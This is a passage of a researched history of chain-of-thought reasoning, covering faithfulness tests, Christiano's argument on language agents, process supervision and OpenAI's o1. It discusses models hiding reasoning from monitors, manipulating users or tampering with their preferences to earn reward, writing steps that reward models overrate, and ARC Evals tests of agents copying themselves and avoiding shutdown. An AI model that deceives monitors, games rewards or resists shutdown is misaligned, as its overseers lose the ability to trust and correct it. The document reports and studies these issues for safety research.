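| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
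| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On AQuA, a set of algebra questions that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science sets it did so less than 10% of the time, so those chains usually explained an answer the model would have given anyway.

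A chain of thought can affect the answer without making it more accurate. LogiQA had the second-highest scores for reliance on the chain, but the chain raised accuracy there by only about one point. On HellaSwag the chain made the model less accurate, yet the model relied on it more than it did on four tasks where the chain helped. Accuracy gains, which had made chain of thought popular, were therefore a poor guide to how much a monitor could learn from the text.

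Larger models relied less on their chains of thought on most of the tasks, and models also relied on them less for easier addition problems. This is probably because a model that can solve a problem in one pass has little need for the written steps. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a model of the right size for the task to get more faithful reasoning. That could mean using a weaker model than the best available and accepting an alignment tax, a loss of performance in return for safety.

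Monitoring may still be useful despite this result. A larger model may not need written steps for today's problems but may still need them for harder ones, which could include a dangerous plan. The experiments didn't test this. They used exam questions, which gave the model no reason to hide anything, so they provide little evidence about the deception Lanham had originally wanted to catch. The researchers presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and didn't claim that a model passing it was faithful.

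### What later tests added

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models' measured faithfulness is higher in languages with less training data, which fits the idea that models rely on written steps when they find a task difficult. The study also found a problem with the rewording test. Paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as inserted mistakes did. Under the test's original interpretation, this would suggest that the wording held hidden information. A simpler explanation is that the paraphrases changed the meaning, since they differed from the original text far more than the chains with mistakes did. In some languages, models scored as more faithful on one test and less faithful on the other, so the tests don't all measure the same property.

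Other models have done well on the same kinds of test. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) examined two models that answer questions about sound. Rewording their reasoning made almost no difference to their answers, but cutting it short, adding errors or replacing it with meaningless text often changed them.

The test with dots has the same weakness as Wei and colleagues' version, because nobody had trained the model to use the dots. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) treat internal computation behind filler text as a failure that monitors still have to look for. They propose measurements to distinguish among this computation, explanations made up for an answer chosen in advance, and information hidden in readable text.

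### Christiano's argument

Lanham and Ought wanted to make systems readable. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* discussed whether safety researchers should welcome progress on readable systems even if it made AI more powerful. It was published on 31 July 2023, two weeks after Lanham and colleagues' results.

He wrote it for ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes how the team added a small amount of code to a language model so that it could act as an agent, for example by running programs. They then tested whether the agent could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Publishing the details could help other people build better agents, which some people concerned about AI risk saw as a reason for secrecy, but Christiano disagreed.

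By a language-model agent he meant a system that breaks a task into parts people can understand, gives them to a language model and connects the results in a way people can also understand. AutoGPT, a popular program that had a model pursue a goal one step at a time, was his example. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main danger of an AI takeover comes from training ever larger systems as black boxes to get good results.
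2. An agent that works in readable steps can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, and its steps are easier to check.
3. At any given level of ability, the world is therefore safer if AI relies more on such agents and less on larger models.
4. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and much less on agents. If that continued, someone could later make AI much more powerful very quickly by improving the agents. Making those improvements now would leave fewer for later.
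5. Time to prepare will be worth more when AI is more powerful, because researchers will have better systems to study and governments will take the risks more seriously.
6. Faster progress on agents is therefore about neutral for safety, and possibly good, so the fear of causing it is a weak reason to keep test results secret.

Christiano put rough numbers on the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose better agents bring powerful AI one day closer now, but slow later progress by *r* days, and a day later is worth *v* times as much as a day now. The net benefit, in present days, is

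$$rv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable, and that a later day was worth about twice as much as a present one for technical safety work. At those values the benefit is zero. He expected the value of time for policy work to rise much more, which would make the benefit positive. But if *r* were only 0.2, a later day would have to be worth more than five present ones for there to be any benefit. The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody had measured, and he called his view tentative.

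He was more confident about publishing test results. He thought better knowledge of AI's abilities would help companies take precautions and governments respond, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He strongly discouraged speeding up agents as a way to improve safety, because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements and safety researchers would add little.

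### His evidence about chain of thought

To support that last point, Christiano wrote that people found chain of thought independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before the company trained GPT-3. He thought it spread slowly because it didn't yet work very well and few people had access to the model.

He worked at OpenAI during that period, so he was in a good position to know, but he cited no documents and named no one. If he is right, the case that any one group was indispensable is even weaker. But his account doesn't rule out an early safety influence, since the people discussing the idea at OpenAI could have included alignment researchers.

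Christiano also noted with some pride that he had described a similar approach. In ALBA, his 2016 alignment proposal, models would solve harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting up tasks, and he thought a 2015 post had essentially the same picture. Both came before Ling's work on algebra, but he was summarising them in the vocabulary of 2023, and nothing in the Google researchers' papers and talks suggests that they drew on either the proposal or the post.

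### The objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that sharing test results was probably good but rejected the claim about agents. He said AutoGPT didn't work, and he knew of no ordinary task where splitting the work among separate runs of a model beat a good prompt. More importantly, he expected companies to build agents by training them end to end in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to inspect. He also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved.

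Christiano replied that models already did much better when they could think in text, and that they seemed to do so by copying human reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" and offered to bet on widening gaps between snap answers, chain of thought and tool use. He also revised the post to clarify that he was defending better ways of connecting readable steps, not end-to-end training.

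Both men were partly right. OpenAI's o1, released the next year, solved hard problems by thinking at length in text, as Christiano's bet implied. But reinforcement learning was central to how it learned this, and the gains were far from marginal. Christiano's safety argument was about agents whose abilities came from human-designed steps, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a model that learned its own way of reasoning from rewards.

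Another reader asked why, if chain of thought was safe, developers shouldn't rely on it alone and avoid reinforcement learning. Christiano thought such a system probably couldn't compete. He preferred to improve a model's performance with written reasoning, then train the model to produce the improved results directly. The reward would depend on an overseer's opinion of each action, not on what happened afterwards. This was meant to keep the model from using bad means to get good measurements. The training would also move some of the reasoning from the text back into the model, so the plan gave up some readability to stay competitive.

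Some readers thought the readable stage wouldn't last. One argued that once agents could compete with people across the economy, companies would be under enormous pressure to improve them, and nothing would require the improved agents to stay readable. Another reader questioned the claim about using up easy improvements, arguing that people who learned to build good agents now would also get more out of stronger models later. Christiano's estimate for *r* allowed for some later speed-up, but he had no data to settle the point.

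Another concern was that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests. A team member answered that ARC Evals had published only how many agents completed each task, which made models harder to compare.

### Who read it, and who acted

The post reached many people in AI safety. LessWrong's moderators featured it, and it later appeared in the site's vote on the best writing of 2023. Other posts linked to it, including ones on managing the risks of safety research, testing for dangerous abilities, and what AI companies should do. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and a co-author shared Christiano's view and had recently argued in detail that language agents were a particularly safe route to general AI.

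One reader said the post had slightly shifted their view on whether to speed up or halt progress in AI. Another adopted a working rule of keeping methods for training base models private but sharing test results and prompting techniques that make models more capable without adding hidden reasoning. These responses are direct evidence that a safety argument made some capability research look more acceptable, at least to people who might otherwise have kept it to themselves.

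Evidence that anyone acted differently as a result is harder to find. ARC Evals published a report on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude the day after the post appeared, too soon for the public discussion to have prompted it. The report left out transcripts and the design of the agents, among the details most likely to help someone build better agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, later invited proposals for better tests of AI abilities because it believed that plans for governing AI depended on them. Its reasoning overlaps with Christiano's, but it could easily have reached the same view from the international safety commitments it cited.

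No company is known to have linked the post to a decision to build, fund or release a reasoning model. Christiano expected the people advancing AI fastest to be the least affected by what he wanted to share, because they worked with the models every day and already knew what the models could do.

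## Process supervision at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2022–2023

In April 2022, Ought argued that people should judge an AI system's steps as well as its results. DeepMind published an experiment comparing feedback on steps with feedback on results that November, and OpenAI published a much larger one in May 2023. Both teams gave safety reasons for preferring feedback on steps, and OpenAI found that it also produced more correct answers in mathematics. Process supervision is therefore the strongest candidate for safety-motivated work that improved models' reasoning as well as making it easier to read.

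### How a model learns to mark steps

Suppose 16 of the 64 children in a school are left-handed, and a model has to work out how many left-handers to expect among 100 children. Here are three possible solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divide both parts of 16/64 by 16 to get 1/4 | 1/4 of 100 is 25 | Right | None |
| B | Cross out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 1/4 of 100 is 25 | Right | Step 1 |
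| C | Divide both parts of 16/64 by 16 to get 1/4 | 1/4 of 100 is 20 | Wrong | Step 2 |

Solution B reaches the right answer by luck. The same trick, crossing out the 2s in 12/24, also gives 1/4, but the correct result is 1/2. Outcome supervision treats A and B as equally good, so it could teach a model B's trick. It also marks C as wrong without showing that the first step was fine. Process supervision catches the mistake in B and shows where C went wrong.

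A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that learns to give marks like those in the last column. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and after each step it estimates the probability that the step is correct. Call this *pₜ* for step *t*. If a person has marked step *j* as the first mistake, training increases

$$\log(1-p_j)+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t$$

This is the log of the probability the model gives to the first mistake being at step *j*, so the model learns to find the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) calls this the usual objective and explains that researchers stop at the first mistake because it isn't clear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error.

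The PRM can then choose among *N* solutions that a generator has written to a new problem, a method known as best-of-*N*. OpenAI's PRM scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. Suppose a PRM gave the steps in solution A probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98, those in B 0.05 and 0.98, and those in C 0.97 and 0.04. The scores would be 0.95, 0.05 and 0.04, so the system would return A.

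Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier was an outcome reward model (ORM). Nothing in an ORM's training labels distinguishes A from B.

### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. For the approach that relied most on outcomes, they started by prompting the model with five worked examples. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and they trained it on those with the right answer, then repeated the sampling and training. For the main process-based approach, they trained the model to imitate the human-written GSM8K solutions.

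The DeepMind researchers also trained a process-supervised reward model (PRM). Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of the model's solutions, using GSM8K's reference solutions for comparison. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

On the test problems, each system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The researchers counted wrong final answers, and also how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step:

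| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarded by an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
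| Imitated, then rewarded by an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitated, then rewarded by a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on outcomes did almost as well as feedback on steps when only the final answer mattered. It also needed much less human input, a few tokens per problem rather than the hundreds in a written solution.

The difference was in the reasoning. With majority voting, the model rewarded for final answers wrote faulty steps in nearly a fifth of its correct solutions. In one problem, it had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and doubled the 6 to get 12. Nothing in the training discouraged this nonsensical explanation, since the final answer was right.

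The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from 200 solutions per system and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to judge a step faulty for it to count, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, even though it had been trained on the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. When they used the ORM instead of final answers as the reward, faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In school mathematics, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit of step labels without paying anyone to label steps.

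Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not hold in other subjects. A bad step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but a system that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings. They hoped that reasoning steps that people can understand would help with "detecting when ML systems may be using deceptive or unethical actions" to get results that look good.

Their second safety argument concerned tampering. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by changing what they want to something easier to provide. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, changing users' preferences later doesn't increase the reward for that action. The assistant might still change them, but training wouldn't encourage it to. GSM8K offers no opportunity for manipulation or tampering, so the experiment couldn't test either argument. The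 researchers also cautioned that a written chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning.

### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained on human feedback, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems.

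OpenAI paid people to mark each step of a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but didn't help, or were subtly misleading. One problem asked for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model called the numerator *x*, wrote *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5 and rearranged this to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, which makes *x* 14.

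The researchers mostly chose solutions that their latest PRM rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, because labelling obvious mistakes would have wasted money. The PRM must have missed a mistake in each one. After each round, they retrained the PRM and used it to select more such solutions. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, each label on solutions chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The method requires knowing the final answers, so OpenAI's process supervision still used outcomes to select which solutions people labelled.

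OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on steps from 75,000 solutions. The researchers had used 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems for training, so they tested on the other 500.

In the conference version of the paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) give these scores. The second column is for questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, which came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's training data:

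| How the system chose an answer | MATH, 1,860 solutions per problem | Newer questions, 100 solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The process reward model's lead on MATH grew as it had more solutions to choose from, so it was better at rejecting the convincing wrong solutions in a larger pool.

The two reward models were trained on different data, though. The ORM had about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the PRM had solutions selected to fool it. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test on much smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained each small reward model on the same solutions with a different kind of label. Step labels gave the best results with every amount of data. An ORM also did better when its labels came from the large PRM's assessment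 of the whole solution than when they came from final answers, probably because the PRM rejected solutions like B in the left-handers example.

This result seems to conflict with DeepMind's, but Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the difference. In their small-scale test, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and DeepMind had few step labels. They attribute the PRM's success to its more informative labels, a reason unrelated to safety. Almost every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake somewhere, so marking the first mistake gives the reward model much more information than labeling the whole solution wrong.

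### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", and that it is more likely to produce reasoning people can interpret. An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer method, and companies competing to release the most capable model may refuse to accept that loss. Since process supervision also gave better results, the researchers said it had a negative alignment tax, which might lead more developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim about the negative tax with "at least in the math domain".

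The experiments support the part of this claim about performance, but they don't measure safety. The researchers judged each chosen solution by its final answer, so they didn't find out whether the solutions the PRM chose had fewer faulty steps than those the ORM chose. They relied on DeepMind's result for that. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments were about capabilities and connected to safety only by analogy. It is hard to say what an "aligned" chain of thought would be in a mathematics problem, other than a correct one.

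OpenAI also hadn't rewarded the generator for its reasoning. It announced that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but its researchers write in the paper that they deliberately left the generator alone and trained only the reward models that chose among its solutions. The safety argument is about what a model learns when developers reward its steps. DeepMind had tried this, and a PRM worked no better as a reward than an ORM. The PRM led to 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty steps, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for the ORM. DeepMind trained its PRM on few labels, so a better one might have done more.

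The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels. A developer who can check answers automatically gets outcome supervision almost free, and could spend the savings on more computing power. Process supervision might then carry an alignment tax, even if it performs better when both methods use the same number of solutions.

### Alignment researchers and mathematics researchers

Alignment and capability researchers wrote both papers. Two of DeepMind's three lead authors, Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar, had earlier worked together on how to stop AI systems from tampering with their feedback. Another author, Geoffrey Irving, had proposed that people supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. The third lead author, Nate Kushman, had published a method for solving algebra word problems in 2014, and co-authors Antonia Creswell and Irina Higgins had worked on logical reasoning.

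OpenAI's team leaned more towards capability. Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, two of the paper's four primary authors, had worked on the 2021 verifiers. Hunter Lightman, another primary author, was on a team called MathGen. "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning," he said in TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. In the profile for his July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, he described his research as improving "reasoning and reliability" (Lightman, 2023). Among the other authors, Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist, and that July he and Leike began jointly leading a new alignment team. John Schulman was known mainly for reinforcement learning, but had also co-written an influential 2016 list of AI safety problems.

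The influence of safety research is better documented here than in any earlier episode. Uesato and colleagues cite Ought's essay and say they took the distinction between process and outcomes from blog posts and informal discussion. Lightman and colleagues cite both the essay and the paper by Uesato and colleagues, and thank Uesato and his co-author Francis Song for feedback.

It is less clear that OpenAI needed the safety argument. It had used verifiers since 2021, and locating mistakes more precisely is an obvious way to improve them. In June 2022, before either paper appeared, Yifei Li and others published a verifier that took individual steps into account. They wanted to improve reasoning, and they labelled the steps automatically by matching intermediate results. DeepMind tried a similar method and got 15.9% of answers wrong, slightly more than with an ordinary ORM. Li's version also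 did slightly worse on GSM8K, but Uesato and colleagues note that it improved results on many other tests. So capability researchers were already getting some benefit from labelling steps, without using human labels.

OpenAI added expensive human marking on a large scale, collecting 1.1 million labels before discarding some. The safety case could have helped to justify the expense. The researchers thank Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, for encouraging them to collect more data, but they don't give his reasons.

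### Labels without people

Other researchers soon looked for ways to avoid paying labellers. The best-known is Math-Shepherd, from late 2023. To label a step, a model finishes the solution from that point several times, and the label is the proportion of attempts that reach the known answer. *Athena* (2025) gives the formula. For *T* attempts with final answers *yⱼ*, and a correct answer *y\**, the label is

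$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(y_j=y^*)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

This needs no human judgement of the steps, but it takes a lot of computing. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a version with 15 solutions per problem and 8 attempts from each step. If each solution had five steps, that would be 600 attempts for one problem.

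Math-Shepherd also labels a step by how likely it is to lead to the right answer, rather than by whether it is sound. In solution B, crossing out the 6s is invalid but gives 1/4, and almost any attempt to continue from there will reach 25, so Math-Shepherd would give the step nearly full marks. *DuaShepherd* (2025) uses two reward models to label new solutions. One, trained on PRM800K, scores a step's correctness, and the other, trained on Math-Shepherd's data, scores its potential to reach the right answer.

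Labeling a step by its potential to lead to the correct answer may be good enough if only scores matter. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that Math-Shepherd used its PRM both to rank solutions and to train a model by reinforcement learning. But the safety argument for process supervision was that a person had approved each step. Math-Shepherd keeps the step-by-step format without that approval, so it again relies on outcomes, which Ought had objected to.

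Later projects get their labels in other ways:

- *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, to judge the steps.
- *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.
- Liu (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, asks an existing model a yes-or-no question about each step an agent takes. With a small model, this raised success on simulated household tasks by more than 20 percentage points over reinforcement learning with one reward per attempt.

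Some researchers have kept the original safety aim. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* examines how people could supervise AI systems on problems too hard for people to check. The researchers trained process-supervised reward models on easier MATH problems and used them to judge solutions to harder ones.

PRMs haven't become the standard way to train reasoning. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes, and that PRM scores are often noisy. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing PRMs usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A model in training can also learn to write steps that a PRM overrates. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that this reintroduces a weakness that developers had avoided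 by checking final answers with a program. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that process rewards hadn't been worthwhile.

OpenAI's 500 test problems may be the part of its project that other researchers use most routinely. They became a common benchmark called MATH-500, and *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) and *FreePRM* (2025) both use it. Lightman and colleagues had set the problems aside only because they needed the rest of the test set for training.

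### What OpenAI did with it

The clearest link between process supervision and OpenAI's reasoning models is the people who worked on both. OpenAI names 21 "foundational contributors" to o1. Four of them, Lightman, Cobbe, Kosaraju and Sutskever, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and three more appear in its acknowledgements. Another, Song, co-wrote DeepMind's paper. Leike is not among the 21. Uesato, like Song, moved to OpenAI, where he worked on testing o1 for dangerous abilities.

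Shared staff don't prove that the projects used the same method. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company got its first convincing results from training reasoning models in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. The process supervision paper came out around then, so the two projects probably overlapped, but in describing those results he doesn't say whether RLSlow used step labels. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of o1's developers credited reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning. That training could have rewarded steps, outcomes or both.

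In November 2023, news reports described a secret OpenAI breakthrough called Q\*, and outsiders speculated that it used process reward models. TechCrunch later reported that Q\* became o1, and that it combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing time in which the model could check its steps. Its report didn't mention a separate model that scored those steps. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training recipe, so outsiders can't tell whether it included PRM800K or anything similar.

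## OpenAI's o1, 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison described the o1 models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI had trained the model to write out the steps without being prompted to, and its answers kept improving with more training and more time to think.

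Researchers at Stanford and Google had published a simple version of this kind of training in March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting.

### Learning from its own right answers

At that time, developers who wanted a model to write steps could pay people for thousands of worked solutions. They could also put a few examples in the prompt, but that usually gave worse results than training the model on plain answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to get the training data from the model itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no working. It goes like this:

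1. Show the model the worked examples and have it write steps and an answer for every question.
2. Throw away every attempt with a wrong final answer.
3. Train the original model on the attempts that are left.
4. Have the newly trained model try all the questions again, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so the loop eventually stalls. For those questions, the researchers told the model the right answer and asked for steps that led to it. One prompt includes the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The steps that follow start from the idea that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout. The researchers removed the hint before training, so the examples looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

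They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, trained only on answers, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K scores were low, but well above the same model's scores without written steps.

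Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers question *x* with steps *r* and answer *ŷ*, and the right answer is *y*. Averaged over many attempts, reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{I}(\hat y=y)\,\nabla\log p(\hat y,r\mid x)$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer has no effect. A right answer makes the whole attempt more likely in future, including its steps, whether or not those steps make sense.

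This is outcome supervision, and it had the weakness that Ought and DeepMind wrote about later that year. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind its correct guesses then goes into the training set. When the researchers tried collecting more varied attempts, they saw the arithmetic scratchpads "diverge into meaninglessness". They called filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

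Training with hints is also awkward for anyone who wants faithful reasoning, because it teaches the model to write a justification for an answer it already has. Lanham's experiments later tested for this kind of reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues wanted higher scores and weren't trying to monitor anything, though they mention explainability as a possible benefit of keeping the steps in a consistent style.

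### What OpenAI disclosed

In their launch announcement, El-Kishky and colleagues wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one wasn't working. They also published two graphs, which show accuracy on a mathematics exam rising with the computing power spent on training and with the computing power spent on thinking. Both plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

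OpenAI disclosed little else about the method. Paper Notes' *OpenAI o1*, a set of reading notes, lists the reward, the mix of training data, the model's size and how attempts were sampled among the details OpenAI withheld. Outsiders had to guess at the method until DeepSeek published one of its own in January 2025.

In July 2024, before o1's launch, a person with knowledge of the project told Reuters that it resembled STaR. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, had no connection with OpenAI or knowledge of the project, but called the prospect "both exciting and terrifying". After the launch, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* described the model as trained on long reasoning chains with a lot of reinforcement learning, and as searching for solutions while it answered. A commenter on LessWrong thought OpenAI had probably used process supervision.

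The announcement contains a little evidence about this last guess. For some of its best results, OpenAI had o1 write many solutions and chose among them with "a learned scoring function", which does the same job as the verifiers of 2021 and the process reward model of 2023. On the AIME, a hard exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when the scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. El-Kishky and colleagues don't say whether the function scored individual steps. But o1 reached 74% without it, up from GPT-4o's 12%, so most of the gain came from the model's own reasoning. OpenAI could still have used step labels during training.

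### Q\* and Strawberry

According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI got its first convincing results from training reasoning models in mid-2023. The public first heard of the work that November, during the crisis over the board's firing of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The day before he was fired, Altman told a summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Fortune (2023) suggested he may have meant a project called Q\*.

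Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they considered dangerous. According to its two anonymous sources, Q\* could solve school mathematics. The letter is the least well supported part of this story, because Reuters never saw it and the researchers who wrote it didn't respond to requests for comment. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both the letter and the project in a message to staff, but a spokesperson said the message had only told staff about media stories, without commenting on whether they were true.

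The project itself is better documented. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Ilya Sutskever led the work. The Marketing AI Institute, citing the same reporting, adds that his team expected models to reason better given more time to respond. Android Authority describes a combined team trying to improve existing models' reasoning and eventually have them do scientific work.

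By the following summer, the project had a new name, Strawberry. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) cited an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) identified Strawberry as the current version of Q\* and reported that OpenAI's leaders had just told staff they were "on the cusp" of the second level on the company's scale of AI progress. At the time, people often exposed language models' weaknesses by asking how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", and many assumed the name referred to this. Hunter Lightman, who had worked on the mathematics team and on process supervision, said that as far as he could tell, someone had been eating a box of strawberries when the team needed a name.

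### What persuaded the company

Lightman told this story on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, in the episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. All three guests are among o1's foundational contributors and recorded the episode soon after the launch, so it is the best account of what convinced the people who built the model.

Brown had built poker programs that played better when they had longer to think. He said that o1 followed years of research, much of which had failed, and that OpenAI's leaders had kept investing because they believed "something in this direction had to work". Lightman had doubts. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for it. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of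 those systems.

Lightman also read the model's chains of thought. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and that it should take a step back. He had long hoped to see this behaviour, which the team called backtracking, but hadn't expected it from a model that only predicts the next token. Brown said the researchers had discussed at length how to build it in. They then let the model think for longer as a baseline, and backtracking appeared without anyone having designed it.

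Readable reasoning therefore helped to persuade the team. The test score showed that the method worked, and the text showed that the model had started to solve problems differently. This was not a safety reason, since a developer who cared only about capability would have wanted the same information.

Journalists described commercial pressure too. Reuters reported that OpenAI was racing to show that its models could do advanced reasoning, and Metz (2024) presented o1 as an attempt to stay ahead in a crowded market. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati linked the planned launch to the company's search for capital in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business*. An outside commentator quoted by GZERO Media (2024) thought the timing fitted OpenAI's attempt to raise its valuation, reportedly to about $150 billion. These pressures better explain the release of an unfinished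 model in September than the decision to start the research years earlier. Brown explained the research in general terms, saying that the company's actual priority was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lightman described in terms of the share of valuable jobs that AI can do.

None of these accounts gives safety as a reason for spending money or assigning staff. Consistent with this, OpenAI's list of contributors credits Jerry Tworek with overall leadership of the research and puts safety work in a separate section with its own eight leads. Some people, including Boaz Barak, appear in both sections, but none of the 21 foundational contributors is listed under safety.

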